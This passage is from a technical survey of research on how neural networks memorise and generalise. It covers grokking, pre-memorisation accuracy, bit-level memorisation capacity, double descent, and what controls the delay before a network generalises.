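With enough weight decay, these networks changed abruptly twice. The first change was ordinary grokking, which left training and test accuracy both high. Later, training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% to about 65% while test accuracy stayed high, because the networks had discarded the memorised labels. Test accuracy alone would not have shown this second change.

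Doshi and colleagues could even locate the memorising, in a network with 500 hidden neurons. Neurons that take part in modular addition have weights that rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. The researchers split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, with strengths c₁, c₂ and so on, and computed the inverse participation ratio

Σ c⁴ / (Σ c²)²

which is 1 if a single frequency carries all the strength, 1/2 if two share it equally and 1/97 if all 97 do. The neurons fell into a group with high ratios and a group with low ones. When the researchers removed neurons starting from the lowest ratio, the network gradually forgot the wrong labels but still answered new pairs correctly. When they started from the highest, it lost the ability to answer new pairs but kept the wrong labels.

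A network can also start to generalise before it memorises, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer on four-digit additions and gave 5% of the training sums false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the falsely labelled sums, although it had never seen their true answers. It began to memorise the false answers only after step 5,000.

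Even after the network had memorised the false answers, it kept computing the true ones. When Du and colleagues translated the activity of an intermediate layer into a prediction, it gave the true first digit for about half of these sums and the false one for about a tenth. One layer later, the false digit had almost completely replaced the true one. In a second task, the network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Erasing the mentor's identity from its internal activity also made it worse at giving the false answers it had memorised, even though looking up a stored answer doesn't require knowing who the mentor is. Memorisation here relied on the general method, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network used separate neurons for it. The two experiments differ in architecture, task and amount of corruption, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different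 results.

Researchers also cannot use wrong labels to tell whether the network has memorised the correctly labelled examples, because recalling a correct label and computing it give the same answer.

### Accuracy before the model copies

Maths problems with written solutions let researchers examine correctly labelled examples too. Each problem has one final answer but usually many ways of reaching it, so a model can be right without copying. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, used this to study fine-tuning, in which an already trained language model trains further on a particular task. By the end of fine-tuning, a model can often reproduce nearly all its training solutions, so its final training accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on new problems. *Memory Dial* (2026) supports this with a training method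 that has an adjustable setting for how strongly a model memorises. Turning it up raised the accuracy of the small model GPT-2 on questions it had seen but hardly changed its accuracy on unseen questions.

Kang and colleagues proposed an earlier measurement, pre-memorisation train accuracy, which is roughly the best accuracy a model reaches on a training problem before it starts to copy the reference solution. In one of their examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The reference solution computes 48/2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72. A model that first reaches 72 with different wording has probably learned to solve such problems, while one that goes straight from wrong answers to the exact wording of the reference may have learned only that text.

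The measure has two ingredients. Accuracy, Acc, is the share of the model's sampled solutions that end in the correct answer. Perplexity shows how closely the model follows the reference solution:

Perp = exp(−(1/n) ln P(y | x))

where x is the problem, y the reference solution, n its length in tokens and P(y | x) the probability that the model gives to the whole of it. If every token in the reference has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has 0.9, it is 1.11. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of every token.

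An example counts as memorised once its perplexity is no higher than a threshold p. (The sentence in the preprint that defines a memorised example has the inequality the wrong way round, but the formula that follows it is consistent with the rest of the argument.) Masked accuracy ignores correct answers from that point on:

MaskedAcc = Acc if Perp > p, and 0 otherwise

The pre-memorisation accuracy at epoch m is then

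PreMemAcc(m) = min { highest MaskedAcc in epochs 1 to m, Acc(m) }

The minimum lowers the result if the model has since become worse at the problem, which happened only occasionally.

Take an invented problem and a threshold of 1.5:

| Epoch | Perplexity | Accuracy | Masked accuracy | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
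| 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

At epoch 3 the model does slightly worse than before, so the minimum is its current accuracy, 0.5. From epoch 4 on, the model is copying, so its pre-memorisation accuracy is capped at the earlier best of 0.6 even as its accuracy rises to 1.0. Suppose that on a second problem the model never exceeded 0.1 before it began to copy. Its final accuracy is 1.0 on both problems, but its average pre-memorisation accuracy is 0.35, which is the test accuracy Kang and colleagues would expect.

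### How well it matched test accuracy

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama3 8B from Meta and Gemma2 9B from Google, on two collections of problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH contains harder competition problems. For each pairing of model and collection they made between 11 and 14 runs, with peak learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.0005, from one to twelve epochs, and all, half or a quarter of the training data. They then compared average pre-memorisation accuracy with test accuracy at checkpoints throughout the runs. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, came out as follows:

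| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The two quantities were nearly equal as well as correlated. Kang and colleagues then tried to predict the gap between training and test accuracy for Llama3 on GSM8K. Their measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the true gap, while three older measures had correlations between −0.72 and 0.59.

Pre-memorisation accuracy also predicted how robust a model's answers to individual problems were. Kang and colleagues took models that could solve almost every training problem and made them begin their solutions with a phrase that the reference solution did not use, such as "First" or "We know that". A model that understands a problem should still be able to solve it from there. Accuracy fell considerably, and much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on those with high. This is good evidence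 that low scores identify answers that depend on the exact wording of the reference solution. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) also used small changes to test models that had memorised logic puzzles, and found that accuracy on unseen puzzles kept improving while memorisation grew.

Kang and colleagues also used the scores to choose what training data to add. In each of five rounds, they selected training problems with a pre-memorisation accuracy below 0.75, used a GPT model to rephrase them, and trained again with the rephrased versions added. On GSM8K, Llama3 reached a given test accuracy with half as many examples as it needed when they chose the problems at random. On the three easiest levels of MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B needed about two-thirds as many as with random selection.

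### The threshold and the choice of task

The fit depends on the threshold p. For each model and collection, Kang and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best matched test accuracy. The measure therefore cannot fully replace a test set, though it seems to need only a little test data. For Llama3 on GSM8K, a threshold fitted on one to three runs also worked on the remaining runs, as long as the fitted runs varied enough in test accuracy and memorisation. A threshold fitted on half of the test questions worked on the other half. A single adjustable number also gives little freedom to fit a dozen different runs.

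A sharp threshold is still a crude way to sort examples. If a problem has one obvious solution, a capable model may give the reference solution a high probability without having memorised it. *Beyond Compression* (2026) also found that models deliberately overtrained on 200 maths problems mixed word-for-word recitation with ordinary problem-solving in the same checkpoint, which made tests based on the models' answers noisy.

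Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, studied fine-tuning that continues after test accuracy has levelled off. They compared epochs 3 and 10 of one run with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K test problems was almost the same, 75.6% and 76.4%, but the perplexity of the reference solutions was more than four times as high at epoch 10. Adding unfamiliar opening phrases to the test problems lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points at epoch 3 and by 4 points at epoch 10. The later checkpoint was also 2.1 points worse on average on six other sets of problems. These accuracy differences are small and come from a single pair of checkpoints, but they suggest that a flat accuracy curve can hide a decline as well as progress. Repeating the same text may be part of the cause. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model that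 repeatedly saw the same solution to each problem with one that saw a new solution each time, and concludes that repeated solutions make the acquired skill fragile under later training.

The measure also needs tasks with many valid solutions. In modular addition, the answer is a single token. If the network gives that token a probability of r, its perplexity is 1/r, and its accuracy is r when answers are sampled from the network's probabilities. Masked accuracy therefore can't reach 1/p, where p is the perplexity threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the masked accuracy of every example would climb to about 0.67, and the example would then count as memorised whether the network had stored the answer or worked it out. Kang and colleagues narrowed their title from "LLM Reasoning" to "LLM Mathematical Reasoning" when they presented the work at ICML 2025.

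Kang and colleagues showed that pre-memorisation accuracy tracks the level of test accuracy, but not that it can predict a sudden jump. They compared it with test accuracy at the same checkpoint, not a later one, and their models learned to solve problems before they copied the solutions. Du and colleagues saw the same order in their addition network, but name grokking as a known exception. The measure also could not follow a grokking run, because once the model has memorised an example, that example's pre-memorisation accuracy can never exceed the best value it reached before. In the modular-addition run of Nanda and colleagues, the measure would have stopped rising thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose sharply.

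## Counting memorised information in bits

Leave-one-out scores and recitation tests deal with one example at a time. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network has memorised in total. Their unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They define memorisation of a text as the extent to which using the network shortens the text's compressed form. They then subtract the reduction that a reference model, which captures the general pattern of the data, would also give, and call the remainder unintended memorisation.

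### Code lengths

Compression works by giving likely messages short codes and unlikely messages long ones. If a message has probability p, its ideal code length in bits is

−log₂ p

so a message with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and the code lengths of the tokens add up to the code length of the text. This is the loss in different units, since a loss of 0.693 per token is one bit per token.

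Suppose that a target model has trained on the sentence "Ada lives in Tromsø" and a reference model has not. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Reference probability | Reference bits | Target probability | Target bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/256 | 8 |
| lives | 1/32 | 5 | 1/8 | 3 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tromsø | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/4 | 2 |
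| Whole sentence | | 28 | | 14 |

The target model shortens the code from 28 bits to 14, so it has memorised 14 bits. Ten of them come from the last token, which is hard to predict without knowing where Ada lives. A code that used no model and treated 2,048 possible tokens as equally likely would use 11 bits per token, or 44 for the sentence. The target model's code is 30 bits shorter. Sixteen of those bits come from general patterns in English, which the reference model has also learned, and the other 14 are unintended memorisation.

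In general, the unintended memorisation of a text x is

M(x) = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max{p_target(x), p_ref(x)}

where p_ref and p_target are the probabilities that the two models give to the whole text. The formula contains a maximum because a compressor with access to both models would use whichever gave the shorter code. If the target model needed 35 bits for the sentence about Ada, the compressor would use the reference model's 28 bits, and the result would be 0 rather than −7. Adding up M(x) over the training set gives the total.

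Morris and colleagues base their measure of memorisation on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. More familiar measures of information describe averages over random draws, but they needed one that applies to a particular model and a particular text. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they use the code lengths that the models assign to the text as a substitute. The calculation doesn't include the size of the target model, and the complexity of its weights is a separate measure.

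### Data with nothing to learn

With ordinary text, it is hard to say how much of a model's knowledge is general. Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was an independent random choice from 2,048 possibilities, so a string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No reference model can do better than a uniform guess on such data. Every bit that a trained network saves is therefore a bit it has memorised:

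memorised bits = 704 × number of strings − total code length

Networks memorised small sets of strings almost completely, so the memorised total grew in proportion to the dataset. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total stopped growing. This maximum is the network's capacity, the most information that this kind of network can store about its training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, for example, a network with a million weights could hold 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each. If it trained on 10,000 strings, it would still hold 3.6 million bits, an average of 360 bits per string.

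For networks that choose between labels, the equivalent is a random-label control, a comparison run that keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with random ones. Song and Ye count the bits stored in such a run as

M = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p(y | x))

where V is the number of possible labels, p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the label y of training example x, and the sum covers all training examples. Their networks for arithmetic modulo 113 had 115 possible outputs (113 numbers and two symbols). A label that the network gives with certainty therefore contributes 6.8 bits, and a label with a probability of 1/4 contributes 4.8. A label with a probability of 1/1,000 contributes −3.1, because the network would have done better to guess. Half of the division table modulo 113 has 6,328 entries, so memorising random labels for all of them takes about 43,000 bits.

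Even random data contain accidental patterns. If a fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100, a network can lower its training loss slightly by giving heads a probability just above one half. In *Memory 1* (2026), Ziming Liu trained a single layer of weights on random labels and concluded that it exploited such patterns. They do not carry over to new data, so it is right to count them as memorised.

A random-label control shows how much a network can memorise, and how quickly, when there is no rule to learn, but the same network may memorise a different amount when there is one. In the addition network of Du and colleagues, for instance, the memorised false answers appeared only after the network had computed the true ones. A network trained only on random labels would have no such calculation to build on.

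### How much fits into one parameter

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers and give their range as 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but their capacity estimates come from small models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They used the two largest models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, only to test a formula for membership inference, which is working out whether a given text was in a model's training data.

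Across the small networks, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits at half precision (16 bits of memory per parameter) and 3.83 at full precision (32 bits of memory). Doubling the memory thus raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the added memory did not store training data.

During training on random strings, the number of memorised bits climbs and then levels off. With a small dataset, this happens when the network has stored everything; otherwise, it happens near the network's capacity. In a graph caption, Morris and colleagues give the capacity of a network with 6.86 million parameters as 23.9 MB. This must be a slip for about 24 million bits, or 3 MB, as their table of capacities implies. A capacity of 23.9 MB would be 191 million bits, or 28 bits per parameter, but a half-precision parameter has only 16.

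### When the data outgrow the network

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text, using deduplicated 64-token passages from the web collection FineWeb. They trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes. Unintended memorisation rose with dataset size until the text contained more information than the network could hold. It then fell, and the networks began to generalise. Networks trained on the largest datasets could complete passages from their training set word for word hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

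The loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity, so more training data made the network worse. The loss fell quickly once the dataset exceeded that capacity.

This is a form of double descent, a name Belkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its best-known version, researchers train larger and larger networks on the same data. The test error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which a network can only just fit its training set, and then falls again. Fitting a curve to points on a graph shows why a peak can occur. If the curve has fewer adjustable numbers than there are points, it cannot follow every error in them. If it has exactly as many, usually only one version passes through all the points, and it may have to swing wildly to do so if they contain errors. With more adjustable numbers, many versions fit, and training tends to find a smoother one.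 Enlarging the dataset while keeping the network the same size crosses the same threshold in the opposite direction, from a network that can fit all its training data to one that cannot.

Counting in bits allows the information in a dataset to be compared directly with the capacity of a network. Suppose a reference model needs 256 bits to encode a typical passage. A network with a million parameters and a capacity of 3.6 million bits would be full after about 14,000 passages, and the test loss should peak at roughly that dataset size. Morris and colleagues found that the peak occurred where the information in the dataset matched the capacity they had estimated from random strings. This agreement is good evidence that the capacity estimate is also meaningful for real text.

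Double descent may matter little for large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. One likely reason is that common practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits, remove the peak. The paper also warns that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a network's complexity.

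In the 2025 preprint, Morris and colleagues wrote that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. They were comparing networks trained on datasets of different sizes, not describing a late jump in generalisation within one training run. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses "grokking" in its abstract.

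Morris and colleagues suggest that a full network generalises because it can no longer store each passage separately and has to share information between them. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tested a similar idea with transformers of four sizes. They trained the networks to add and subtract single-digit numbers, without the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with about 1,460 parameters, solved the missing problems in all 40 attempts. The other three, with between 5,260 and 10.6 million parameters, learned the training problems but failed all 40. On a list of 50 capital cities, the smallest network learned only 8% of the facts, while the others learned them all.

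Four missing problems are a very small test, and the smallest network learned only a narrow skill. When Barron and White gave it problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right. Generalisation also doesn't require a lack of space. Song and Ye found that some networks generalised immediately on modular division even though their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to memorise the training set. They use capacity to predict how fast each model memorises, and use that speed to predict which models grok.

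### Has the network really filled up?

Measuring a network's capacity requires training it until it stores as much as it can. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier experiments often ended before that point. If every run uses the same batch size and number of steps, the network trains on each example a tenth as often when the dataset is ten times as large. They list Morris and colleagues among those who trained this way. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained language models on invented biographies and measured 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100.

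Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". For each number of facts N, they looked for the narrowest network that could learn all of them, showing each network every fact up to 40,000 times. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the main part of the network had to grow faster than the number of facts, roughly as N^1.5. When they also tuned settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of N, and a network 19 units wide learned 49,920 facts.

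This is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter because most of the parameters were in the table that gives each name its own list of numbers, and that table grew with the dataset. In the largest run, it held 99% of the parameters. The 49,920 facts contained about 14 bits each, or 700,000 bits altogether, and the whole network had about 321,000 parameters, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter. The figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 on the six largest datasets.

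More training therefore did not bring the estimate up to 3.6. Part of the difference probably arises because Basareh and colleagues required the network to get every fact right, while Morris and colleagues also counted partial knowledge, such as a token whose probability had risen from 1/2,048 to 1/4.

The architecture matters too. Liu, in *Memory 2* (2026), found that the capacity of a two-layer network changed with its activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input. In a three-layer network, making the hidden layers wider raised capacity in proportion to the width, although the number of parameters grew roughly with its square. The number of bits per parameter is therefore not a constant that holds for all networks:

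| Source | Network and training data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Small transformers, random strings | 3.51 (half precision), 3.83 (full precision) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Language models, invented biographies | 2 (1,000 encounters), 1 (100 encounters) |
| Basareh and colleagues | One-layer transformers, random facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers, random labels | 0.785 |
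| Liu | Two-layer network, random labels | 2.4 |
| Liu | Single layer of weights, random labels | 1 |

Whether the number of memorised examples levels off can depend on the training settings. In the *Memory 1* experiments, Liu used the same learning rate for layers of different widths. The number kept rising slowly for the narrowest layer when it should have levelled off, and for the widest it fell below its earlier peak. Liu attributes this to the learning rate being too low for the narrowest layer and too high for the widest.

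Networks may also leave some examples unlearned even when they have room for them. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), a transformer trained on 50,000 rows of real-world data learned 46,811 of them. With 100,000 rows, it learned 86,776, so it evidently had room for all 50,000 in the first run. The paper does not explain why it missed more than 3,000 of them.

### The choice of reference and code

With real text, the result depends heavily on the reference model. If a better reference model needed only 20 bits for "Ada lives in Tromsø", the target model's unintended memorisation would drop from 14 bits to 6, even though the target had not changed. Morris and colleagues describe the reference model for their text experiments differently in two parts of the preprint, which makes the exact numbers harder to interpret. The random-string estimates avoid this problem.

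A target model can also encode a text in fewer bits than its reference model without having memorised the text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) notes that a shorter code may mean that the target has learned a reusable pattern better, memorised the particular text, or both. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the memorisation of private details, gives the example of a model fine-tuned on a specialised task. Compared with a general language model, it will seem to have memorised details it never saw, because it has learned the task.

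*TRAP* therefore splits the fine-tuning data in half at random, trains the target model on one half and trains the reference model in the same way on the other. Whatever the two halves have in common then cancels out in the difference between the two models' log probabilities for a text. Averaged over many such splits, this difference equals counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without the text. A single pair of models gives only a noisy estimate, but training it takes far less compute than training hundreds.

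The choice of code introduces a further error. A model's code length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, and it can be far too high. For example, a language model may need more than three bits for each digit of π, although a short program can print any number of them. A network that had stored a million digits would appear to have memorised millions of bits. The difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. Tiwari and colleagues consider it unclear whether a definition based on Kolmogorov complexity can separate memorised text from merely common text in practice.

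These choices matter a great deal in a grokking run. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues had about 3,800 training pairs, and each answer is worth log₂ 113 = 6.8 bits, which makes about 26,000 bits in total. If the reference gives every answer equal probability, the network holds nearly all 26,000 bits both during the plateau and after the jump, because it gives its training answers a probability close to 1 at both stages. The count drops to zero at both stages if the reference already adds correctly, even though the network gets most pairs outside its training set wrong during the plateau. The count would fall at the jump only if the reference were trained in the same way on different pairs, with enough of them to suddenly generalise too.

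## Why memorising comes first, and what sets the delay

Two things about grokking still need explaining: why training reaches the memorising solution first, and why it later moves on to the general one.

### Two competing solutions

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) deal mainly with the move from memorising to generalising. They suppose that the network can form a memorising circuit, which gives the right answers only on the training set, and a generalising circuit, which gives the right answers on every example. Each circuit adds to the logits, and the network's answer depends on the total.

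A circuit is efficient, in their sense, if it produces large logits from small weights. Efficiency matters because training with weight decay roughly minimises

training loss + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and λ the strength of the decay. Larger logits lower the training loss even after every training answer is right, because they bring the probability of the right answer closer to 1. Larger weights raise the second term. If the generalising circuit is the more efficient one, training can lower the sum by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout. On unseen examples, however, the memorising circuit's wrong answers carry less and less weight, and test accuracy rises.

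A delay also requires the network to learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct everywhere and the other correct on the training examples but confidently wrong elsewhere. Training could change only how strongly each table counted. When the general table was efficient but slow-growing, the test loss fell after a delay. When it was inefficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables grew equally fast, there was no delay. The researchers set the slow growth by hand, and they leave open why real networks develop generalising circuits more slowly.

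### How the amount of data tips the balance

The memorising circuit has to store something new for each added example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. The generalising circuit already produces the right answers for the added examples, so it should need no change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that to produce logits of a given size, the memorising circuit needs a squared weight norm of 0.1 per example and the generalising circuit needs 200 in total. The generalising circuit then needs the smaller norm once the training set exceeds 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

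They tested the idea on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorising, and others on large datasets to isolate generalising. For the second group, they checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had identified. For logits of a given size, memorising did need larger weights as the dataset grew, while the size of the weights needed for generalising stayed the same. Individual runs varied widely around this pattern.

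The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalised will lose its general ability if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because weight decay then favours memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and they observed it in networks trained first on all the pairs and then on small subsets. Final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero once the subset fell below a certain size. That size was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength, λ, affects neither circuit's efficiency. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, since the networks saw no new examples that could have overwritten the old skill.

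Near the critical size, the two circuits might also share the output. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs showed what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to a middling test accuracy (83% in one example). Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, because only a few runs showed semi-grokking, which was possible under the theory but not required by it.

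Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs. If their critical size was also below 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the table, they would probably have generalised with more training.

### Fixed features first, better features later

The efficiency account depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer as weight decay is reduced.

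Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They used plain gradient descent, without weight decay, to train a two-layer network on addition modulo 23. The test loss still fell well after the training loss, and the weight norm grew during training.

In what they call lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like

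f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f for how strongly each weight affects the output on input x. These sensitivities serve as the network's features. While training is lazy, they stay as the random starting weights left them, and the network only finds a new mixture of them, much as linear regression does with fixed columns of data. In rich training the features themselves change to suit the task.

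A one-weight example shows how the scale of the output determines which of the two occurs. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target output of 1. If α is 1, w has to rise to 1.41, and the sensitivity of the output to w, which is 2αw, grows by 41%. If α is 1,000, w has to rise only to 1.0005 and the sensitivity grows by 0.05%, so the model fits its target with practically unchanged features.

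Kumar and colleagues analysed a network that learns a quadratic function of D inputs. This takes on the order of D² examples if the network's features stay fixed, but only on the order of D if they adapt. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, a lazy network, whose features are nearly fixed at first, can therefore fit the training data but will generalise badly until those features begin to change. In their account, generalisation is delayed only when the starting features suit the task poorly, the network starts lazy, and the amount of data is intermediate. With too little data the network never generalises, and with a great deal the test loss follows the training loss.

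The best evidence for this account is how easily α controls the delay. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, lowering α eliminated the delay and raising it made the delay longer. Lowering α also eliminated the delay on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in a network whose large starting weights had caused it. The researchers didn't change those weights, so their size can't have been essential. Large starting weights are one of several things that make a network lazy. *Position* (2025) therefore treats grokking as a result of poor initialisation, which researchers can fix by starting in the rich regime.

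The two accounts fit together fairly well. Memorising is quick because a lazy network can use its random features straight away, and weight decay can help push the network out of that state. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives both stages mathematically. The network first moves quickly to the lazy solution. Then, while still fitting the training data, it moves much more slowly towards smaller weights and the rich solution. But Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how long the change from lazy to rich takes, and they say the role of optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, is poorly understood.

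### Model size decides which solution comes first

Memorising does not always come first. Song and Ye measured when it does, using two-layer transformers of many sizes trained on half of the division table modulo p, for the ten primes from 97 to 139. For each size, they recorded T_gen, the first epoch at which accuracy on the unseen half reaches 99%. They also recorded T_mem, the first epoch at which a network of the same size reaches 99% training accuracy on an equally large set of random examples, which it can only memorise. If T_gen is shorter than T_mem, the network should learn to divide before it has time to memorise.

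The memorising time depended mainly on how full the network would be. The labels contain

K = ½ p(p − 1) log₂(p + 2)

bits. A network with P parameters can store about 0.785P bits, according to a random-label measurement of capacity, so the labels would take up a fraction

f = K / (0.785P)

of the available room. For f between 0.018 and 0.513, the times for all ten primes lay close to one curve:

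T_mem = 12.068 exp(11.109 f)

For p = 113, K is about 43,300 bits, which would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters. With 200,000 parameters, f is 0.28 and the formula gives 259 epochs. With a million, f is 0.055 and it gives 22 epochs. The formula is a fitted curve, and Song and Ye drew both the inputs and the labels at random, so other data with the same number of bits may be harder or easier to memorise.

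To locate the crossing, they fitted the memorising times again over a narrower range of f, which gave 2.94 exp(15.5 f). They fitted the generalising times with

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For p = 113, the three formulas give roughly these numbers of epochs:

| Parameters | Memorising, wide fit | Memorising, narrow fit | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 259 | 210 | 120 |
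| 300,000 | 93 | 50 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 7 | 20 |

With the narrow fit, memorising becomes faster than generalising at around 240,000 parameters. With the wide fit, this happens at a larger parameter count, and the two times stay close together beyond that point, so the formulas do not determine the crossover size very precisely.

The smallest networks learned neither half of the table. Mid-sized networks generalised at once because T_gen was shorter than T_mem. In larger networks, T_mem had fallen to about T_gen or lower, so they generalised only after a delay.

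The same race explains how networks with ample capacity to memorise can still generalise at once, if they find the rule sooner. For p = 107, a network of about 137,000 parameters could store nearly three times the information in its labels, yet at least one of its ten runs had no delay. For p = 113, the smallest networks to master both halves of the table had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters, which suggests that they had found something more compact than a list of answers.

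Song and Ye say that consistent grokking begins at the smallest size for which all ten runs have a delay. Across the ten primes, this size was closely correlated with the measured crossing (a rank correlation of 0.988) but was consistently smaller, typically by 32%. The offset also changed with the training settings. In the cases they could measure, it was about 60% with a weight decay of 0.3 and 78% with 0.01, so the method must be recalibrated for each set-up. The agreement is not an independent forecast, because T_gen and the delay come from the same accuracy curves. The averages also exclude about a quarter of the random-label runs, which never reached 99% in 5,000 epochs.

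Many of the delays are also very short. With p = 113 and about 138,000 parameters, the shortest delay in ten runs was two epochs, or 26 training steps, compared with about 8,500 steps in Nanda and colleagues' run. Song and Ye's comparison explains which solution a network reaches first much better than it explains a long plateau.

### Why larger tables may not produce grokking

The fitted formulas led to a prediction that Song and Ye could check on new data. As networks grow, T_mem levels off at a few epochs while T_gen keeps falling, so the curves should cross a second time. Consistent grokking should occur only between the two crossings. Setting T_mem equal to T_gen gives

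γf − b ln(γf) = R(p)

where γ is 15.5, b is 1.11 and R(p) collects everything that depends only on the prime. The left side can't go below b(1 − ln b), about 0.99. R(p) shrinks as p grows and reaches that minimum at p = 167.89, where the two crossings merge. For larger primes, generalising should be faster at every network size. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

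At 193, 197 and 199, no network size that Song and Ye tried had a delay in all ten runs, although 30 of the 190 runs at 199 still had one. The curves were fitted only up to 139, so getting the general trend right was a fair success. Their boundary was less exact, since Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191.

### What brings generalisation forward

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied several training settings together. The experiment covered 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted the time at which they did so with

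T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network, D the share of the table in the training set, η the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ the weight decay. Every exponent is negative, so raising any of the four brings generalisation forward:

| Quantity | Exponent and standard error | Speed-up from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 times |
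| Weight decay | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 times |
| Learning rate | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 times |
| Width | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 times |

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.732), or 82% with added terms for the task and for interactions between the settings. In one of these interactions, weight decay matters less when data are plentiful. T is measured from the start of training, so it differs from the generalisation delay, but the two are close when the network memorises early.

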